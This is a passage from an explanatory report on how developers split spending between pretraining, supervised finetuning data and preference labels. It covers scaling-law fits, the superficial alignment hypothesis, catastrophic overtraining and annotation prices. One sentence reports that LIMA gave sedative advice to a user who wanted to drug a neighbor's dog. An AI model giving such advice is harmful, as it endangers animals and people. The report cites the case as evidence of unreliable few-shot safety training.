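where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A smaller b means faster improvement. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The curve therefore gives about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The fitted values of b for the same model imply these relative gains from ten times as many examples:

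| Task | b | Gain in score from 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 7.77 | 34% |
| Precise instructions, closely matched training data | 11.90 | 21% |
| Precise instructions, general training data | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 10% |

These gains require many more examples, but performance did not plateau at 1,000. Even precise instruction following, such as answering within a word limit, kept improving, and did so faster when the training data resembled the test. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts a mathematics score above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples.

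An analysis of wrong answers helps reconcile LIMA's result with this one. The models were supposed to break each problem into sub-questions and then state the final answer after a marker. Mistakes in that format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the data grew. Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA dataset and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging the same answers with the comparison prompt from LIMA, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. This is strong evidence that, at least in mathematics, preference judgments can miss the gains that extra data brings. On the questions that combine two facts, however, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

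However, some of the rise may come from additional training rather than from the new examples. Every run made three passes over its data, so the largest mathematics run made nearly four times as many updates as the run on 1,000 problems. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of updates fixed and found that many passes over a small set of long worked solutions beat fewer passes over a larger set. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet, but it suggests that developers should try training longer on the examples they have before paying for more, at least for reasoning data.

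### A thousand worked solutions

Early in 2025, two projects extended LIMA's claim to hard mathematics, where it had looked weakest. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 difficult questions with long step-by-step solutions written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 57.1% on AIME with 817 examples, while an earlier approach with about 100 times as much supervised data had scored 6.5%.

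Both groups explain the result much as Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA. Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples are enough only if pretraining has already covered the subject, and they point out that Llama 3 was trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text, roughly twice the entire training corpus of Llama 2. The s1 results support this explanation. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions correct, yet the model gained 23 points from them, so it probably learned to work at length and check itself, and not much new mathematics.

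The count of 1,000 examples leaves out much of the work, though. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been through its developer's post-training. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini write solutions to all 59,000 questions in their pool before they picked 1,000, and Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems, partly by running strong reasoning models on them. Compared with the 1,000 examples Muennighoff and colleagues picked, choosing 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, gave AIME scores about 30 points lower on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. But a developer who has already paid for 59,000 solutions saves only some GPU time by training on fewer.

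Larger datasets could still win. These are the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues list for models with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Starting point for s1 | 26.7% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| s1, without added "Wait" | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The solutions came from different teacher models, so quantity isn't the only difference. One AIME problem is also worth 3.3 points. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) gives better evidence because it varied the amount of data within one collection. On general science and reasoning tests, scores rose when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and had not levelled off at 500,000.

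Other results favor small datasets. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) used 1,000 lightly filtered examples and added persona descriptions to the prompts in both training and testing. Its model beat OpenThinker2-32B, which was trained on a million examples, by about 22 points on the 2025 AIME, but the change to the test prompts means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the datasets. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also generally supports small datasets, reporting that fewer than 1,000 examples are often sufficient and that adding more sometimes does harm.

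The results probably differ in large part because the projects used different tests. Competition mathematics is a narrow subject that the pretraining data of recent base models covers heavily, whereas the tests in *NaturalThoughts* require knowledge from many fields.

### How much does finetuning add?

The dispute over the hypothesis has lasted partly because "knowledge" and "style" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one. For a given model and task, they ask for the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a score of at least δ:

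C = min { length(P) : score(P with the model) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of changes to the weights, so the measure can compare LIMA-style finetuning with URIAL-style prompting. Nobody can compute the minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it.

Before tuning, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, to reach its best score of 58.4%. After its developers' full post-training, it scored 82.8%, and extending the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. That post-training included GSM8K's own training problems, which may account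 for part of the improvement.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues read this as support for the hypothesis. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the hypothesis never required a few examples to bring a model to its best possible score. That is a fair defense, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. It is also little help in deciding how much data to buy. They count only the size of the finished program, not the data used to find it, and a 151-kilobyte adjustment may still need a full training set.

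### What the first thousand buys, skill by skill

A hundred to a thousand examples are enough to teach a model format, tone and when to stop, provided they are consistent and include the kinds of exchange that users will have. Adding more examples of the same sort brings little benefit for the effort.

A few examples can also teach a model when to answer and when to refuse, but not reliably. LIMA's training data included 13 examples about harmful requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it gave advice on sedatives to a user who wanted to drug a neighbor's dog. An and colleagues found that models could learn when to refuse from a few hundred refusals without the requests that prompted them, so models seem largely able to recognize harmful requests before SFT.

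Finetuning on a thousand long solutions can greatly raise reasoning scores in a subject that the base model has covered thoroughly. In other cases, scores rise slowly with more data, and a stronger base model helps a lot. On the curves fitted by Raghavendra and colleagues, Llama-3-70B scores about 53% with 100 mathematics examples, while Llama-3-8B scores about 47% with 1,000.

A thousand examples are far too few for long tasks that use tools. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to fix software problems that each took roughly a hundred steps. The share of problems it fixed rose from 6.2% with no examples to 57.8% with 60,000, and began to level off only after 48,000.

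SFT can teach a model new facts, contrary to the strictest form of the hypothesis, but a general set of demonstrations won't. Raghavendra and colleagues finetuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy on questions that required combining an event with another fact rose from 12% to 37%. If they had first trained it on older questions of that type, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%. The model with that earlier training reached 71% when the event was in the prompt.

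## How much pretraining can finetuning data replace?

A thousand demonstrations can turn a base model into an assistant only because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. A developer who wants to pretrain less needs to know how much extra finetuning data would make up for a smaller pretraining corpus. The best measurements of this cover narrower targets than everyday instruction following, such as Python code, translation and mathematics papers. The amount needed varies enormously between targets.

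### Pretraining measured in finetuning data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much finetuning data pretraining saves. They trained models of many sizes on Python code, both from scratch and after pretraining on English text. If a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after finetuning on D_F characters of Python, a model of the same size trained from scratch needs more Python, D_F + D_T characters, to reach the same loss. The difference, D_T, is the "effective data transferred", the amount of Python that the English pretraining replaced. In their example, a model with 40 million parameters was finetuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and the English pretraining replaced about 1,000 times that amount.

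When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Data is "scarce" when there is no more than a tenth of what a model of that size would need to get within about 1% of its best possible loss.

Because α is low, ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so pretraining matters less as the finetuning set grows. For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula makes pretraining worth 475 times the finetuning data at 300,000 characters and 72 times at 3 million. The fit is rough, since the first figure is about half the value read off the measured curves. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, about as much as using 100 times more finetuning data. Models trained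 from scratch on a fixed amount of Python eventually stopped improving as they grew, but pretrained models kept improving.

The content of the pretraining corpus also mattered. When half of it was code in languages other than Python, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. Extrapolating the two fits to a model the size of GPT-3 suggests that, before any finetuning, pretraining on text alone is equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on the mixture is equivalent to 4.1 billion. Hernandez and colleagues call this estimate speculative because GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than the models they trained.

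English web text contains some Python, so part of the apparent transfer could have been ordinary training on Python. To check this, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the corpus, about the amount needed to explain their result. If stray Python had been the explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5 instead, so most of the original effect probably came from English text.

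This experiment measures the value of the pretraining corpus as a whole, but not the value of adding another billion tokens, because the corpus stayed the same size throughout.

### The transfer gap

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pretraining as well. Working at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Barnett took 15 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each checkpoint then went through finetuning on between 10 and 1,100 tokens from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. The formula fitted to the results was

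L(p, f) = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

- L is the loss on unseen text from the target dataset, p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of finetuning data.
- A × p^(−α) is the pretraining term, which shrinks towards zero as pretraining continues.
- G is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that would remain after unlimited pretraining.
- f^(−β) is the finetuning term, which shrinks the whole bracket, including G.
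- E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself.

The paper describes p sometimes as tokens and sometimes as training steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, but the fitted values only make sense with steps. If p were in tokens, the pretraining term would be close to zero at the first checkpoint, but the loss kept falling well after that.

One dataset was an encyclopedia of an invented world, with biographies written by GPT-3.5. At the last checkpoint (143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens), the pretraining term for this dataset is 284.766 × 143,000^(−0.730), or about 0.049, and G is 2.570. Unlimited further pretraining would therefore remove only 0.049 out of 2.619, or 1.9% of the reducible loss (L − E). Doubling the finetuning data would remove 8.2%, because it multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.123).

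For recent mathematics papers, the pretraining term is 0.040 and G is only 0.166. Unlimited pretraining would remove 19.5% of the reducible loss, and doubling the finetuning data would remove 4.0%. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for all five datasets. The last column shows the factor by which the finetuning data would have to grow to make up for halving the pretraining from 143,000 steps to 71,500.

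| Dataset | Transfer gap G | Removed by unlimited pretraining | Removed by doubling finetuning data | Finetuning data needed to offset half the pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 1.9% | 8.2% | 1.1 times |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 7.4% | 8.4% | 1.4 times |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 17.8% | 10.4% | 1.8 times |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 1.6% | 14.6% | 1.04 times |
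| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 19.5% | 4.0% | 8.5 times |

A model can't learn the history of an invented world from more web text, so the encyclopedia has a large gap. Mathematics papers share notation and theorems with older papers, which the pretraining corpus contained. The cat genome has a small gap even though DNA is nothing like English. Barnett attributes this to the genome's very high irreducible loss of 2.677. If the sequence is mostly unpredictable, a model has little to learn from it, however it was trained. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining helps a lot or that no training helps much.

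Larger cuts in pretraining make the differences between datasets extreme. The first checkpoint came after 256 steps, or about half a billion tokens. Matching the last checkpoint from there would take about 5,400 times as much finetuning data for the encyclopedia, which is still only 6 million tokens instead of 1,100. For mathematics papers, the formula gives a factor of more than 10²³, so no real collection of papers would be enough. Both factors lie far outside the range of the experiment and shouldn't be taken literally. But finetuning data can plausibly replace pretraining most easily when the pretraining had little to do with the target.

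The formula also shows how to split a budget for a model of fixed size that has only one target. Let s be the share of the reducible loss that unlimited pretraining would remove. The cheapest way to reach a given loss satisfies

spending on pretraining ÷ spending on finetuning data = α × s ÷ β

If 143,000 steps is the right amount of pretraining for the encyclopedia, the ratio of pretraining spending to finetuning data spending is 0.11, so the developer should spend nine times as much on encyclopedia text as on pretraining. For mathematics papers the ratio is 2.5, so the developer should spend 2.5 times as much on pretraining as on papers. But a developer with only 1,100 tokens of mathematics should collect more papers first, because a few more pages cost almost nothing compared with training on billions of tokens.

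These estimates are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17, and if the true value is zero, further pretraining could in principle remove all of the reducible loss. On the encyclopedia, a version of the formula without E predicted held-out runs just as well, so the data provide little evidence about how much loss is reducible. Barnett also tested only one model size.

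The datasets are also domain texts rather than instructions with responses, so the table doesn't give an exchange rate for SFT. An assistant has many target tasks, and the gap is probably small for rewriting an email and large for questions about a company's internal procedures, so a developer who wants one model to do both can't use a single rate.

### Translation and summarization

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, come closer to SFT, because their finetuning examples pair an input with a desired output. Working at Google, they pretrained bilingual models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and finetuned them on translation and news summarization, with up to 25 million examples. They fitted

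L = A ÷ (X^α × D^β) + E

where D is the number of finetuning examples and X is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining data. The table shows how much of the reducible loss each doubling removes when finetuning updates all of the model's weights.

| Task | Double the model size | Double the pretraining data | Double the finetuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 30% | 14% | 10% |
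| English–Chinese translation | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| Summarization in four languages | 15% | 7% | 6% |

Because the factors multiply, doubling one removes the same percentage of the reducible loss whatever the amount of the other. To make up for halving the pretraining data, a developer would need 2.6 times as many finetuning examples for German, 2.3 times for Chinese and 2.4 times for summarization. These rates vary much less than Barnett's, perhaps because the tasks are more similar.

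Zhang and colleagues conclude that finetuning benefits more from a larger model than from a longer pretraining run. By the standard estimate, doubling either model size or pretraining data doubles pretraining compute. But they varied the pretraining data only for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 84 to 283 billion tokens, and even 84 billion is more than four times what the Chinchilla ratio recommends for a model that size. A small model already trained on that much text should gain more from added parameters than from more text, with or without finetuning, so the result is not a clear recommendation to put extra compute into model size.

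The multiplicative formula is not firmly established either. Zhang and colleagues also tested an additive formula, in which the benefit of more finetuning data doesn't depend on the base model. For pretraining data, it predicted held-out translation results almost as well as the multiplicative formula and held-out summarization results slightly better. The multiplicative formula also has no transfer gap, so it implies that enough pretraining could remove all of the reducible loss. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data by a factor of only 3.4, compared with more than 500 for Barnett, so their results can't show whether the benefit of more pretraining runs out.

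The returns to finetuning data also depend on the finetuning method. LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, doubling the examples removed only 2% to 5% of the reducible loss, so results depended more on the base model. Zhang and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for a few thousand examples and full finetuning for millions. But full finetuning usually made the models worse at learning from examples in the prompt, and the decline was often larger with more finetuning data.

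### Pretraining against annotation, in dollars

Doubling the pretraining data rarely costs the same as doubling the finetuning data. *Pre-train or Annotate?* (Bai, Ritter and Xu, 2021) compared the two at actual prices, for models that find entities and the relations between them in descriptions of laboratory procedures. Students labeled sentences for $13 an hour, or $0.44 to $1.02 per sentence depending on the type of text. The alternative was to pretrain a specialized model, ProcBERT, on 12 billion words drawn mostly from scientific articles and chemical patents, which took 74 hours on rented Google chips and cost about $620.

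In the table, "labels only" means using BERT-large, a free general-purpose model, and spending the whole budget on annotation. "Pretraining and labels" means paying for ProcBERT and spending the rest on annotation. The scores are F1 for finding entities, which is high only when a model finds most of the right entities and includes few wrong ones. In both settings, the models could also use labeled sentences from a related type of text.

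| Budget | Chemical patents, labels only | Chemical patents, pretraining and labels | Lab protocols, labels only | Lab protocols, pretraining and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
| $1,500 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| $2,300 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 74.1 | 75.9 |

With a $700 budget, pretraining ProcBERT leaves $80 for labels, enough for 133 patent sentences instead of 1,166. As the budget grows, extra labels add less and pretraining becomes worth its price. Pretraining and spending the whole budget on labels broke even at about $1,085 for patents and $775 for lab protocols. Without the labeled sentences from a related type of text, the break-even point for protocols rose to about $1,395. Results for relations followed the same pattern, though less consistently at $2,300.

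Pretraining and annotation also helped with different entities. At the $1,395 break-even point, both models scored 73.5 overall on lab protocols. ProcBERT did better on entities that appeared in neither model's labeled data (57.2 against 55.8), while BERT-large did slightly better on those that appeared in both (85.4 against 84.8). Bai and colleagues suggest first buying enough labels to cover the common cases, after which pretraining helps more with the rare ones.

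Labels have an advantage at small budgets partly because of how the study accounted for pretraining. It tested only completed runs, so a developer with $700 couldn't spend $200 of it on a partial run. It also charged the whole cost to one project. A team that needs several models for the same domain can share a pretrained model among them, which lowers the break-even budget for each.

The dollar amounts come from an earlier generation of much smaller models, and extracting entities is a very different task from holding a conversation. BERT-large was also free only because Google had already paid to pretrain it. The experiment therefore supports spending a small budget on annotation rather than on a second, specialized round of pretraining, but it doesn't support skipping the first round. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents today faces a similar choice, with different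 prices.

### When more pretraining makes finetuning worse

All the formulas so far assume that more pretraining helps, or at least does no harm, but Hernandez and colleagues had already found an exception. With more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first and then finetuned. They called this "ossification", as if pretraining had made the weights too hard to change. However, they hadn't adjusted their training settings for finetuning, and thought that better settings might have fixed the problem.

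Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a decline in a more realistic setting and named it catastrophic overtraining. They finetuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a set of conversations with human preferences. The checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following, than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. The base model's benchmark scores had kept improving, so they did not reveal the decline.

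The same team found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500. The 8-billion-parameter model in the first section's compute example had 1,875. The 2,500 figure is not a general limit, since the turning point moved with the finetuning data and settings.

Springer and colleagues think that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula that makes the idea precise. For small changes to the weights,

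rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

Curvature, or sharpness, is how steeply the pretraining loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. If finetuning moves two models' weights equally far, the pretraining loss rises twice as much in the model with twice the curvature.

Springer and colleagues tested this without finetuning by training models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, the gains from pretraining outweighed this extra fragility, but eventually the loss after adding noise began to rise with more pretraining. Finetuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped curve.

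A lower learning rate changes the weights less, which protects what the model learned in pretraining but can keep it from learning the new task. Choosing the best rate for each task removed the decline in some cases but not others. Models finetuned on grade-school mathematics still got worse at predicting ordinary web text as pretraining grew longer. On two small classification tasks, performance on the finetuning task itself also eventually declined.

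They also proved that this can happen in a very simple network, made of two d × d matrices multiplied together, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Suppose noise with variance γ² hits every weight. Learning one more pattern of strength σ then changes the expected loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

The σ² term is the benefit of learning the pattern, and the 2dγ²σ term is the harm from giving the noise one more pattern to disrupt. When σ is below 2dγ², learning the pattern does more harm than good, and long pretraining adds the weakest patterns last. This shows that overtraining is possible in principle, but not how many tokens it would take in a language model.

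### Too many tokens, or too low a learning rate?

Springer and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the OLMo-1B result. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and all the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run. The later checkpoint had therefore trained on more tokens and reached a lower learning rate. Barnett also used checkpoints from single runs, as did Zhang and colleagues, so their pretraining exponents may mix the same two effects.

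Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the harm. In simple settings, training tends to raise the sharpness to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The sharpness stops rising there because steps of that size become unstable in sharper regions. Lowering η lets the model settle in a sharper region, where finetuning does more damage.

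Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The model's sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall, and forgetting after finetuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens were the main cause, forgetting should have risen steadily through the constant phase. The sharpness of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model with a similar schedule, followed the same pattern. Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational.

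Learning rate decay probably doesn't fully explain why longer pretraining makes models more fragile. In their experiments with small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and longer runs still produced more fragile models. Longer runs on their schedule also spend more steps at low rates, which might account for some of the difference. But nobody has cleanly separated the effect of low rates from the effect of training length in a large model.

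In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, either lowering the learning rate in one of the usual ways or keeping it constant to the end. The table compares the constant rate with the best of the usual schedules, in points averaged over several benchmarks.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT |
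|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |

Pretraining with a constant learning rate gave a worse base model but a better finetuned one. Yano and colleagues tried a wide range of finetuning learning rates for every model, so a poor choice of finetuning rate probably doesn't explain the reversal. The advantage also held when they added mid-training and when they pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. The 0.3-point gain is too small to matter much by itself, but the reversal means that a developer who chooses a pretraining recipe by its base-model scores could choose the wrong one.

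Watts and colleagues, whose team includes some of the researchers behind the original overtraining result, again found that ordinary training made small models more fragile as the token count rose. They reduced this with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights w that still work after a small disturbance e:

minimize over w the largest value of loss(w + e), for any e no longer than ρ

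Each update first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute per step. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, the method cut forgetting after finetuning on code by 80%. Finetuning on general instructions matters most for an ordinary assistant, but it showed the smallest gains, probably because instruction data is more similar to the pretraining text.

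The compute this method requires is more reasonable if a developer uses it only near the end of pretraining. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and applied the method for another 50 billion, or about 1% of the total. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced forgetting after finetuning on mathematics by 31% and the damage from quantization by 40%. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run.

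There are cheaper fixes at the finetuning stage. Rofin and colleagues compared finetuning runs that had reached the same SFT loss and found that those with lower learning rates forgot less. They recommend the lowest rate that doesn't hurt performance on the target task. Developers can also mix pretraining text back in during finetuning, as OpenAI did to limit InstructGPT's drop in benchmark performance. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this can improve performance on the target task too. The same study found that a model could train on scarce target data up to 32 times before overfitting, so repeating examples may be a cheap alternative to buying more.

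Overtraining is a weak argument for moving money from pretraining to finetuning data. The decline in OLMo-1B was only a few percent, it came at more than 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, and better training settings might have prevented much of it. These experiments also stop at SFT, and longer pretraining may affect the returns to reinforcement learning differently. SFT costs little compared with pretraining, so a developer of a small model can easily test for the problem by finetuning several checkpoints along the way. It makes sense to keep pretraining only while the finetuned versions are still improving.

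## How should an annotation budget be split between demonstrations and preferences?

A developer who already has a base model can spend an annotation budget on demonstrations for SFT or on preference labels for DPO or RLHF. OpenAI used both to build InstructGPT without trading one off against the other, but two later studies held the total budget fixed and varied the split.

### The same number of examples, split five ways

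In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues finetuned models on four tasks, one at a time.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary |
| Helpful conversation | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's response to a reference response |
| Precise instructions | Share of instructions obeyed, where a program can check them (IFEval) |
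| Grade-school mathematics | Share of correct answers (GSM8K) |

The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% going to SFT. The rest went to preference labels for DPO, which followed SFT. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with smaller models from both families as a check. A demonstration and a preference label each counted as one example, so the main results don't depend on prices at a particular time.

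With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, splits with more preference labels generally performed better, and the researchers suggest about three preference labels for every demonstration. KTO, an alternative to DPO, gave a similar pattern.

On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, models trained on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations for SFT, did about as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. The larger set had twelve times as many demonstrations (15,000 versus 1,250) and a third more preference labels (5,000 versus 3,750). In the LIMA experiments, training on up to 16 times as many examples of one kind also brought no improvement.

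The mathematics result may understate the value of extra demonstrations. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 demonstrations must have included multiple solutions to many of them. The preference labels came from a separate set of problems, so adding labels also added new problems. Even the best split in mathematics was only modestly better than SFT alone.

### Why DPO fails on a base model

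With no SFT at all, the results were poor, particularly in mathematics. One test problem describes a shopper choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered as follows after different kinds of training:

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
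| None | $200, with no working |
| 10,000 preference labels | No answer: it sets up an unknown, then repeats the same meaningless sum |
| 1,000 demonstrations | $94: it uses the right format and finds that the heels cost $99, but subtracts the $5 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preference labels | $104, with correct working |

The researchers checked 50 answers from each model by hand and found the same problem more widely. DPO on the base model encouraged some step-by-step working but didn't teach the required format or make the answers much more accurate. It also made the answers rambling, with an average length of 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data and 446 for the model that had started with 1,000 demonstrations.

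Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and the base model often gave an answer without any reasoning, so learning to reason in steps required a large change. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly.

Another possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred response gains relative to the rejected one, so making both responses a hundred times more likely leaves the loss unchanged. The researchers had generated both responses in each pair with a model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. If both were written in steps, DPO would probably have done little to make step-by-step answers more likely in general. SFT directly raises the probability of the demonstrated format.

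A few demonstrations are enough because they only need to make the right kind of answer likely. Preference labels can then separate good answers of that kind from bad ones. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before preference training improved GSM8K results by 15% to 20%. The benefit was more gradual on precise instructions, and the larger models eventually improved at following instructions and writing summaries with preference labels alone.

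Something similar happens with reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) split 20,000 examples of a protein-function task between SFT and RL. The model's F1 score was 0.77 with no SFT, 0.95 with 20% of the examples used for SFT, and 0.92 with 40%. SFT alone did worse than RL alone.

But a model doesn't always need demonstrations before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek improved a base model's reasoning with verifiable rewards and no SFT. The model learns from its own attempts, so its initial success rate can be low but not zero. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and several of them wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. If a base model never succeeds at a task, a few demonstrations may be the cheapest way to get it started.

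### What an annotation costs

Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce mathematics demonstrations at $0.0023 each and preference labels at $0.0011 each, at February 2025 prices. For human work, they used prices from earlier papers of $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference label. A demonstration therefore costs about twice as much as a label when a model produces both, and between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much when people do.

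The human figures are less reliable than they look. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the $0.67 by multiplying 304 words of text by Google Cloud's list price for classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, so it isn't a price anyone had paid. The demonstration price comes from a 2021 paper by Kiela and colleagues on Dynabench, a project for building language benchmarks, so it predates the long answers that people now expect from assistants.

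More recent prices for human preference labels vary by a factor of about 100. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, estimated that each pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and each judgment takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book; Lambert, 2025) puts a human label at about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, compared with less than a cent for AI feedback.

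Expert work costs much more. Mercor, one of the largest companies supplying professionals to AI developers, pays its experts more than $85 an hour on average, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Some earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Sacra also reports that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers spend, so an average expert hour costs the customer roughly $120 to $140. At $130 an hour, an answer that takes an hour to write costs $130 and a five-minute comparison costs about $11, a ratio of about 12 to 1. That is far above the ratios from cheap crowd work, but it falls to 2 to 1 if the expert needs half an hour to find the flaw in one of two long proofs.

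Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* assumes that each expert data point costs $100, which looks reasonable at these rates for work that takes most of an hour. On that assumption, the 600 annotations used to train SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would have cost $60,000, while the compute for training cost $360.

For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers buy tasks with automatic graders. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced these tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate of $2,400 of training compute per task. Both allocation studies leave compute out of the budget, which is reasonable for DPO on short examples but wouldn't be for tasks like these.

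Developers also buy preference data in large contracts, which the price per item doesn't reflect. Lambert describes about $500,000 as a smaller contract, typically delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early material thrown away. At $1 to $10 per label, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels, well beyond the range of either allocation study. Preference labels also work best on responses from the model in training or a close relative, so they lose value when the developer changes models. Because demonstrations keep their value, a developer who expects to train several models should count part of their price towards the later ones.

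### When the price ratio changes

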